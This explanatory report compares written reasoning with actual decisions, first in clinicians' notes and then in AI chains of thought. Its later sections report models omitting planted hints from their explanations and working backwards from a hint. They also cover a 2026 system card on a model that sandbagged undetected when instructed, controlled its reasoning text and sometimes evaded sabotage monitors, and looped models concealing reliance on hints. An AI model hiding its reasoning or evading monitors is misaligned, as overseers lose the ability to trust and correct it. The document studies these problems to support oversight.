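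Observers were less often able to confirm a documented examination when it covered a part of the body other than the one the patient came about. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, they could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region (5%), compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat (82%). Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, they could not confirm 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations (11%), compared with 22 of 26 ear, nose and throat examinations (85%). Adding up all three groups of complaints that Berdahl and colleagues compared gives 7 of 101 unconfirmed examinations for the region the patient came about (7%) and 75 of 155 for the other two regions (48%).

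So these doctors mostly examined what they needed to and then padded the note. A reader of the man's note can trust "Heart and lungs normal" far more than a remark about his eardrums. His abdomen falls in between, because observers could not confirm 13 of 39 abdominal examinations (33%) in patients with chest pain. But his doctor recorded tenderness, which is much less likely than "normal" to appear in ready-made text. The comparison by region covers only examinations, so it doesn't show whether symptom questions follow the same pattern. The pertinent negatives in line 2 are all answers to such questions.

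Nine doctors from one training programme are a small and narrow sample. Three more took part but withdrew their data, citing privacy, when they learned the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been worse than the rest. Other weaknesses could make the notes look less accurate than they were. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who had passed a test but might miss a manoeuvre that only a physician would notice, and a doctor could have gone back to a patient without an observer. But poor observation can't easily explain the contrast between body regions, because the same observers confirmed all eight ear, nose and throat examinations in patients with ear, nose or throat complaints.

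Human scribes seem to have made little difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries in encounters with a scribe and 52.8% in those without. However, all the scribes worked at one of the two hospitals, and the study was too small to detect modest effects. Berdahl and colleagues suspect that the unconfirmed entries came from templates and from American payment rules that rewarded long lists.

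Two of the researchers, Berdahl and Schriger (2020), later argued in *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* that certain studies, particularly those that evaluate what physicians do, should not rely on documentation. That is awkward for research on diagnostic errors, because most researchers in that field, including Singh and colleagues, worked from charts. The courtroom maxim that an undocumented act did not happen also has an unspoken converse, that a documented act did happen. That converse was wrong four times out of five when the chart recorded a normal eardrum in a patient with stomach pain.

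### Omissions and inventions

A note can leave out something that happened or record something that didn't. False entries are usually more dangerous than omissions. If a note doesn't mention the patient's legs, the next doctor may think to examine them, but if it records "no leg swelling" without anyone having checked, an examination may seem unnecessary.

In 2020, a team led by Saul Weiner used hidden recorders to check physicians' notes against what happened in their visits. Eight trained actors, each playing one of four scripted cases, visited 36 physicians unannounced. In 105 visits, the team counted 455 findings that the physicians had left out of their notes and 181 that they had documented falsely, an average of about four omissions and nearly two false entries per visit.

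Those figures come from *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), a study of real patients by a different Weiner. It covers 49 filmed visits with 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs primary care clinics. Two reviewers compared each note with a transcript of the visit. Only 15 of the 49 notes included every medical issue the patient had raised. For psychosocial issues, such as a shortage of food at home, 92% of notes were complete when the clinician had raised the subject, compared with 45% when the patient had.

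Nearly half the notes also contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but didn't. Some of it may still have been true, because a transcript doesn't show an examination the doctor did in silence.

The reviewers also rated each note from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The notes scored highest on internal consistency (4.6) and comprehensibility (4.5), and lowest on accuracy (4.0) and thoroughness (3.7). Readers can judge consistency and comprehensibility from the note itself, but to judge accuracy and thoroughness they need a recording, which later readers almost never have.

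On a surgical ward round, the most junior doctor writes the notes while the senior doctor talks. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 ward-round encounters at two Australian hospitals and divided the talk into points. They classed a point as "Major" if leaving it out would probably harm the patient's progress or delay discharge. The interns writing the notes recorded 67.6% of the 1,230 major points correctly, omitted 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. One surgeon wanted a urinary drain removed because every line risks infection, but the intern wrote that the catheter and drain were to stay. A patient complained of still feeling nauseous, but the intern wrote that the patient denied nausea. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 89% between interns, and more experienced interns did no better.

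The 4.1% error rate that Treloar and colleagues found is hard to compare with the seemingly worse findings of Berdahl and colleagues, because the two studies searched in opposite directions. Treloar and colleagues started from what people said and looked for it in the note, which catches omissions and contradictions but not entries about things nobody mentioned. Berdahl and colleagues started from the note and looked for its contents in the encounter, which can catch invented entries.

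A single figure therefore can't describe a chart's accuracy. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, recommend treating the record like a diagnostic test for whether an act took place, with a separate sensitivity and specificity for each kind of act. Omissions lower the sensitivity, and records of acts that didn't happen lower the specificity. Their systematic review found 15 reports, from 11 studies, that compared direct observation with charts or with clinicians' or patients' accounts. Chart accuracy varied considerably between clinical actions. Only four of the reports used suitable statistics, and because the search ended in 2004, the review provides little evidence about modern EHRs.

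None of this work measures how often notes leave out reasons. Treloar and colleagues come closest. They define a "Minor" point as one whose omission would do little or no harm, and their example is a doctor talking through a decision, as opposed to the decision itself. A panel that included surgeons and junior doctors had agreed that the decision matters to the patient's care but the thinking behind it mostly doesn't. Interns omitted 40.6% of minor points, compared with 28.3% of major ones. The minor category includes other things, so the rate for reasons alone could be higher or lower.

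### Comparing stated reasons with decisions

A film of the ward round can show what the surgeon said about the drain, but not whether the risk of infection was the real reason for removing it. Psychologists study this kind of question with clinical judgement analysis. They give a doctor many invented patients whose details vary independently, infer from the doctor's decisions how much each detail mattered, and then ask the doctor how much they think each one mattered.

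Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, published in 1995, applied this method to 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. A computer showed each doctor 130 invented patients with raised cholesterol. It described them by 13 cues, including age, smoking, diabetes and the patient's attitude to treatment. The doctor clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Linear regression then found the weights that best reproduced that doctor's answers:

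predicted answer = β<sub>1</sub> × cholesterol + β<sub>2</sub> × diabetes + … + β<sub>13</sub> × personality

All variables were standardized, so a weight of 0 means that the cue had no influence, and a weight near 1 or −1 means that it determined the decision almost alone. No two cues correlated above 0.20, so the analysis could separate their effects. Afterwards, the doctors said which way each cue had pushed them and rated from 0 to 10 how much it had influenced their decisions.

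| Cue | Doctors who said it made them likelier to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient in favour of treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said that a cue had no bearing on their decisions, but they often said that a cue mattered when their decisions didn't show its influence, much as the emergency doctors claimed examinations that observers didn't see. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that family history raises the risk of heart disease but could not weigh so many factors at once.

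Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a doctoral thesis from the same project, measures the gap in other ways. The fitted weights explained on average 42% of the variation in a doctor's answers about cholesterol drugs, and the doctors' stated weights explained 21% when Harries put them into the formula instead. For drugs to prevent migraine, the figures were 64% and 36%. The correlation between a doctor's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.66 for the cholesterol task, which Harries calls moderately good.

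Two statistical points make the doctors look somewhat worse than they were. First, regression tunes its weights to the very answers it then has to explain. With 13 cues and 130 patients, it would explain about 10% of the variation in purely random answers (13/129), an advantage that the stated weights don't have. Second, the last column of the table includes only statistically significant weights. If the formula explains 42% of the variation, the standard error of each weight is roughly

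√((1 − 0.42) / (130 − 13 − 1)) ≈ 0.07,

so a weight has to exceed about 0.14 to count. Cholesterol had an average weight of 0.38. A doctor who gave family history a third as much weight as cholesterol would probably appear in the table as ignoring it.

About ten months later, Harries tested whether the doctors knew their own habits but could not express them as numbers. Harries showed them bar charts of their own and their colleagues' policies and gave them three guesses at which was theirs. Guessing at random would have succeeded 25% of the time. For the cholesterol task, 57% picked out the policy that the regression had fitted to their decisions, and 60% picked out the one they had stated themselves. The doctors knew something about how they decided, but no more than they had been able to express in numbers.

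In another experiment, the computer hid each patient's details, and 30 doctors had to click on the ones they wanted to see. They typically opened about six of the 13 details, but only about four affected their decisions. For the 19 doctors whose policies had stayed stable, the earlier ratings of importance had a correlation of 0.65 with how often they opened a detail, but only 0.46 with how much it influenced them. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), a later paper on these experiments, concludes that the doctors may know how much they attend to a piece of information but not how much they use it. The thesis also found support for a second explanation, that doctors describe how an ideal doctor would decide.

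In line 7 of the chest pain note, the doctor wrote that they considered a heart attack "because of age and smoking". If these results carry over, that is decent evidence that the doctor looked at the man's age and smoking, but weaker evidence that either one affected the doctor's judgment. An auditor can therefore learn more from the note about which options the doctor weighed than about why the doctor chose one of them.

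Harries acknowledges limits to the method. The patients existed only on a screen, with combinations of features that real patients seldom have. A regression describes the pattern of a doctor's decisions but not the steps that led to them. Harries compares it to listing how much of each colour a painting contains without saying where the colours go. The doctors were volunteers, about a quarter of those the researchers contacted.

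### How well do people know their own reasons?

The results for family doctors fit a broader theory from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible. A family history of heart disease is a plausible reason to prescribe, so a doctor would cite it whether or not it had influenced the decision.

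In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, in conditions that tend to change the writer's mind. The writers' opinions shifted, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. People in a control group remembered correctly. A doctor who changes their mind about a patient and writes the note afterwards could make the same mistake in good faith.

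An early critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called the review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

The most substantial recent challenge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In its main experiments, Americans made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the weights a person reported and those estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44. Other participants were paid to work out the weights from someone else's choices, but they were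 less accurate than the people who had made those choices. This suggests the choosers weren't just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

Morris and colleagues also criticize the older research for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes, since only 40% of their own participants did. Harries had considered a version of this objection about the family doctors and rejected it after fitting alternative models.

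The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The doctors' 0.66 lies between the figures for films and homes, so a level of insight that one researcher considers moderate is close to what others consider impressive. The tasks also differ in ways that favour the people choosing homes. About half of those people used a single attribute, which is easy to report, and the researchers had told people in advance to notice how they were choosing. There is also no textbook answer to why someone prefers a large kitchen, whereas a doctor knows which reasons the profession approves of and can give one of those when the real reason is unclear.

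None of these experiments tested the reasons doctors give in actual charts. An interviewer went through every cue with the doctors in Plymouth, while a note contains only what its author chose to write. The physicians surveyed by Yi and colleagues said that their notes usually leave out some of their reasoning. But a regression estimates a doctor's average habit over 130 patients, and a note concerns one. A doctor who generally ignores family history may be telling the truth in writing that it was decisive for a man whose father died at 45. Testing this would require the same doctor to decide about the same man again, this time with a healthy father and no memory of the first decision, which is possible with a model but not with a doctor.

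## Do AI reasoning traces match what the model did?

A researcher can change one fact in a case and run the model again without any memory of the first attempt. Suppose a hospital's model recommends sending the man with chest pain home, citing his two normal troponin results. Three kinds of test could show whether those results were the real reason.

1. Plant a hint. Add a sentence to the record saying that the department is full. If the recommendation changes from "keep him in" to "send him home", the trace should mention the shortage of beds.
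2. Alter a step. Change "troponin normal" to "troponin raised" in the model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. If it still recommends sending him home, the answer did not depend on that step.
3. Change a cited fact. Make the troponin results in the record abnormal and ask again. If they were the reason, the recommendation should change.

These tests compare stated reasons with the pattern of decisions, as the experiments on family doctors in Plymouth did. None of them involves examining the model's internal workings.

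### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues made the hint test well known in 2023. They put worked examples before each question, with the correct answer always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the position of the answer, and wrote plausible arguments for whichever option they had picked.

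In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so even a long trace may leave out something that influenced the answer.

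Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates of 2025 are not inevitable. For hints that presented the answer as somebody's opinion, the overall rate was 53.9%. That kind of hint is a concern for hospitals because charts contain many opinions from senior colleagues. The exact percentages depend on how the runs are classified, and three methods applied to the same runs gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

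Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint. These keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the information when they write the answer, but they may just be keeping the answer short. Somebody who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The large American providers withhold the raw chain of thought, which affects how to read the main clinical study. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One experiment added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT still chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude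 mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, while the other two almost never did.

These explanations were part of the reply, so the study can't show whether the hint appeared in the hidden reasoning, but a doctor using one of these products would see the same kind of explanation. A flat statement of the correct answer is also close to an instruction, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that it may be unsurprising for a model to follow it. Claude's greater openness did not make it more resistant to wrong hints.

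Afolabi and colleagues put the correct answer to their worked examples in position B, much as Turpin's team had done, but the older problem did not recur. When B was wrong in the real question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time.

### Changing the evidence

Altering a step requires access to the chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. Young reports that the answers depended on the written steps considerably more in some tasks than in others. Faithful reasoning on arithmetic problems is therefore poor evidence that a model's reasoning about chest pain will be faithful.

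With closed models, researchers usually change the question instead. Afolabi and colleagues removed text from the question in their main experiment, though they describe it as a test of whether reasoning steps cause the answer. Each model wrote up to five steps, each of which had to include a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then replaced those phrases in the question with "REDACTED", one at a time, and asked again. The answer changed for only about one step in ten, and the rate was similar in all three models.

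The model may still have used the other nine steps. In one of the sample questions, a baby has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. Together these suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. A model might use all four findings and still give the right diagnosis if the silver hair were left out.

The odds calculation used earlier for the blood test shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the odds of a diagnosis are 1 to 10 at first, and each of four independent findings makes it five times as likely:

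- with all four findings, the odds are 0.1 × 5<sup>4</sup> = 62.5;
- with any one removed, they are 0.1 × 5<sup>3</sup> = 12.5.

The diagnosis stays the same whichever finding the researcher removes, so a reasoner that used every finding exactly as it claimed would score zero on this test. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

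They also report that redactions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For ChatGPT, their figures imply rates of roughly 33% and 5%. But ChatGPT had answered only eight of the 100 questions wrongly, so the redactions spoiled more answers than they corrected, and overall accuracy fell by two points. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

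### Right answers and faithful reasons

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tried to measure faithfulness separately from accuracy and consistency. They gave six models 150 questions from the same exam collection, and each model answered and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the mention of one concept from the question and asked again. The faithfulness score, the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer, averaged 23.3%.

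In the paper's worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the expected finding. The answer stayed the same without the jaw and palate but changed without the heart defect, so only the heart defect counted as a cause among the three findings. DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone also counted as causes. The first doesn't appear in the paper's summary of the question, and the second is the answer itself, so it is unclear what removing them would test.

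Bolla and colleagues found that the score was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). It was also lower when a model answered more consistently across ten runs. They conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language.

There is a less alarming explanation. A clear case has several findings that point the same way, so models get it right, repeat the answer and keep it when one finding disappears. In an unclear case, a model may change its answer after almost any edit. Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question three times while trying to keep all the clinical details, and their results show how often that happened:

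| Model | Correct answers | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason did. Some rewordings may have lost information. One version of the newborn question apparently reduced the jaw and palate to "distinct facial features", and the answer changed. Even so, the score clearly mixes a concept's influence with the model's general instability.

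A third finding has a similar weakness. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, which Bolla and colleagues treat as a warning against relying on consensus. But two runs of the same model shared only about 3% to 14% of theirs. The low overlap may reflect differences in wording, or different selections from a long list of good reasons.

The study does show that measuring accuracy and consistency can't replace testing faithfulness. A better test would also remove facts that the model did not cite, to see how often the answer changes anyway. The model would give a probability as well as an answer, so that a finding could count as a reason without being decisive. Jiang and colleagues, in their review of ways to evaluate clinical reasoning, call faithfulness the least well-covered area. They identified only one clinical study that removed steps to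 test causation. It used multiple-choice questions, and they found no such study of the long free-text records that hospitals keep.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless somebody has verified it. They set four conditions: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and it must follow sound standards such as logic. The account can be simplified and leave out some computations, but it must correctly describe what caused the answer.

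Their strongest examples come from research that looked inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. This explanation, which was given on request and was not a chain of thought, resembles a doctor citing the textbook reason for a prescription.

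Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the central claims relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so these figures are approximate.

One reply is that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. If a colleague says "could it be a clot?" and the doctor then examines the patient's leg and finds it swollen, a note that cites the swelling gives a true reason even if it omits the colleague's remark, which only prompted the search. Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that warning. This defence is weaker for the wrong hints that Afolabi and colleagues planted, because the models abandoned answers that were mostly correct, and the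 reasons they gave for the new ones can't have been good.

Another reply is that a trace can be useful to a monitor without being complete. A monitor looking for sabotage needs the trace to reveal sabotage, not to explain every choice of file name. Barez and colleagues accept part of this too, and recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. The remaining disagreement is about what someone may infer from an untested trace.

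Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, show that training can improve traces on one such test. As in the test by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a second model used the chain of thought to predict the first model's answer to a changed question, such as one without a professor's opinion in it. The researchers rewarded chains of thought that made these predictions accurate. They scored the monitor by

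√(share of influenced answers it caught × share of uninfluenced answers it cleared),

which is high only if the monitor does both jobs well. The score rose by 35 points for planted opinions and similar cues. For a broader range of related questions, prediction accuracy rose by only two points. The improvement also failed to carry over to cues that argued *against* an option. The training mostly taught models to disclose a particular kind of influence, and it was not meant to stop them from relying on it.

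### Why a good trace can defeat a monitor

Two experiments by Li and colleagues show why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. In the first, a model searched code for security flaws, and the researchers found an activation pattern that corresponded to the written step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing that pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing randomly chosen patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something that influenced the answer.

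A jury of three AI models then marked each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across the three models that Li and colleagues tested, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one incorrect analysis, the model claimed that a special character hidden in the text would make the program overrun its memory. The jury accepted this argument, although the flaw didn't exist because all three functions involved stop at that character. Even a faithful trace doesn't help a reader who can't recognize the errors in its argument.

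In the second experiment, a monitor detected when a hint from an authority had changed the model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have contributed nothing. Seven kinds of internal analysis failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change, so the trace's faithfulness remained unverified. A hospital that tested its monitor this way would know that the monitor worked on those cases, but not whether the recorded reasons were true.

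### What developers reported in 2026

All this research assumes that a model writes down enough of its reasoning to be worth checking, and the leading developers are becoming less confident that it does. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, states that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. It could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

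*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the card, quotes figures for how often models shaped their chain of thought as instructed. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra did so 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Once a model can shape its reasoning on request, monitors can no longer rely on it being unable to hide things, though it won't necessarily do so.

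OpenAI's card adds that most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The commentary quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as saying that monitors that read both the chain of thought and the actions still work reliably in practice. But these monitors have also become less effective. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most lengths of output.

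The commentator thinks the decline occurred mostly in a few areas, including destructive actions and health questions, and suspects that Astra leaves out reasoning that someone could hold against it. This is one reader's interpretation of a chart, and OpenAI attributes the overall decline to greater capability. A hospital would still want to see the health results separately before relying on Astra's traces.

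*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares OpenAI's statements with those of its main rivals. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful Mythos models. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought slightly more than an earlier version could when testers used the most effective prompt. Its audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models. It also judged the model's reasoning legible and informative, and found that the model had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length.

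### How more internal reasoning leaves less to read

A model computes each token in one pass through a stack of layers. Each pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so for longer calculations the model relies on intermediate results it writes down. A monitor can read these results, but a model that can do more within a pass needs to write down less.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematics problems without letting it write a chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that Astra could solve problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, whereas its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

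Developers can also change the architecture. A looped model sends its numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the whole stack repeats,

effective depth = number of layers × number of loops.

A model that runs its 48 layers four times has an effective depth of 192. Running them eight times would raise that to 384 without producing any more text.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect on small open models whose number of loops they could change. They gave the models the correct answer as a user's guess and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had relied on it. The models would have answered some questions correctly without the guess. If a model gets 40% of attempts right without the guess and 80% with it, at least half of its successes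 with the guess are due to the guess, so the monitor should flag at least half of them. The monitorability score compares the share the monitor flags with that minimum.

When the researchers told a model with 1.4 billion parameters to conceal its use of the guess, going from four loops to eight reduced the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score did not fall consistently on five of the eight tasks, including health. Looped models were also no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The results show that extra loops can reduce monitorability, but because these models are tiny by current standards, they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a leading model.

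The result matters because of a dispute over why monitorability dropped in Astra. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports suggested that Astra uses loops, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this. Korbak attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to training pressure on the chain of thought. The commentary questions whether capability explains all of it, because the drop was larger than earlier trends predicted. If Korbak is right, the problem may be harder to fix, because developers can more easily abandon an architecture than stop making models more capable.

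OpenAI is somewhat reassured that it found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in a secret code within ordinary text. It infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. The commentary objects that someone plotting a revolution can still use a notebook that the police will read if they write down only things like train times. Similarly, a model that recommended discharge because the department was full could write a long, accurate analysis of the troponin results in plain language and never mention the lack of beds.

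### Five conditions for a useful trace

Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. For each they propose something that developers should disclose:

| Condition | How it can fail | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Reasoning moves inside the model | Raw chains of thought and architecture details, to qualified outsiders |
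| People can read it | The text drifts into shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | The text does not reflect the computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes |
| It adds something to the record of actions | The actions reveal just as much | Detection rates with and without the chain of thought |

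The third condition needs several tests because a trace can be unfaithful in different ways. A model may invent reasons after reaching an answer, which testers can expose by planting hints. It may need the text as space for computation even though the words mean little, in which case changing them may make no difference. Or the exact wording may contain hidden information, which a tester can detect by rewording the trace without changing its meaning and checking whether performance drops.

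The later conditions matter only if the earlier ones hold. If Astra answers without writing down any reasoning, a good legibility score for its other traces doesn't matter. The last condition guards against wasted effort, as in Li and colleagues' second experiment, where the final answer alone was enough. This condition may matter less for clinical advice, because a recommendation to send a patient home reveals much less than a series of changes to a computer system.

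Davies and Bearman checked the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies' disclosures as full on the last condition and partial on the other four. They conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator, but this is true only if partial reports count. They chose the five indicators from 21 candidates using their own scores, and they acknowledge that choices between candidates with similar scores are uncertain.

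Davies and Bearman's proposal doesn't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass them. The trade-off is that developers will still measure things too differently for anyone to compare the results, a problem Davies and Bearman themselves complain about. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee improvement, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released the model anyway.

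A hospital that buys one of these models receives at most a summary of the reasoning, so the first condition already fails in practice. It depends on the developer's figures or on an outside evaluator with better access, because it can't check for itself whether the full reasoning is legible or faithful. It can still test the explanations it receives. Before relying on the model's advice about chest pain, for example, it could rerun a few hundred old cases with the troponin result reversed, or with a sentence added about a shortage of beds, and see whether the recommendations and the stated reasons change together.

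## What happens when the record is written for payment, defence or reward?

American insurers pay doctors partly according to what their notes contain. For most consultations the doctor bills one of about five levels, and the note has to support the level billed. For about 25 years that level depended heavily on how many items of history and examination the note listed. This partly explains why, in the study by Berdahl and colleagues, emergency doctors recorded examinations that no observer saw.

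### Paying by the item

The *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* based a visit's billing level on history, examination and medical decision making. The history had to cover the present illness, past, family and social history, and symptoms in up to 14 body systems. A "comprehensive" history, the top grade, required a review of at least ten systems.

The note on the man with chest pain would have fallen short. It describes his pain in ample detail and covers his diabetes status, family and smoking, but the questions in line 2 cover only three or four body systems. The doctor could have fixed this by writing "all other systems negative", which the guidelines accepted in place of separate entries if the doctor really had reviewed at least ten systems. The examination in line 4 also falls short, because it covers four organ systems, counting the vital signs as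 one, and a full examination needed eight of 12. For parts of the body unrelated to the complaint, the word "normal" was enough.

The guidelines were less strict about reasons, and a doctor could leave out the rationale for a test if a reader could easily infer it. At a follow-up visit to a clinic, only two of the three components (history, examination and decision making) had to reach the level billed, so a long history and examination could justify a high-level bill even when the decision was simple. The Hospitalist's *Exam Guidelines* warned that billing this way invites accusations, giving the example of a top-level bill for a common cold.

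A second version of the guidelines in 1997 made the counting more detailed. It replaced looser descriptions of the examination with "bullets", each a specified item to examine. Ohio BWC's *E&M Services 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* (2005), from the state's workers' compensation bureau, compares the two versions. The lowest grade of examination now meant one to five bullets. According to *HCFA's E/M Documentation Guidelines*, many doctors objected that the new rules were too complicated and could detract from patient care. From April 1998, Medicare let doctors use whichever version suited them better.

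Software makes a rule of this kind easy to satisfy. A template can insert a normal finding for every organ system with one click and leave the doctor to delete any that are untrue, so leaving a false entry in the record takes less work than correcting it.

### Paying for the decision

The counting ended for office visits in January 2021 and for hospital and emergency visits in January 2023. Doctors still take a history and examine the patient as they judge appropriate, but the billing level now depends on the complexity of medical decision making or, outside the emergency department, on the total time spent. The AMA, which maintains the billing codes, scores decision making on three elements. The table gives examples and omits the lowest level.

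| Element | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems addressed | An uncomplicated acute illness | A new problem with an uncertain prognosis | An illness that threatens life or bodily function |
| Data reviewed | Two tests or outside documents | Three such items, or the doctor's own reading of a test, or a discussion with an outside clinician | Two of the three kinds in the previous column |
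| Risk of management | A low-risk treatment | A prescription drug | A decision about hospital admission |

Two of the three elements have to reach a level for the doctor to bill it, so the level is always the middle one of the three scores. Three versions of the chest pain note show what this means:

1. The doctor writes only "reflux" and prescribes omeprazole. A coder would probably score the problem as low, the data as low (an ECG and a troponin test, since repeats of the same test count once) and the risk as moderate. The middle score is low.
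2. The doctor adds line 7, which explains why a heart attack was considered and thought unlikely. The problem now scores high, because the rules allow for the work of ruling out a dangerous illness. The middle score is moderate.
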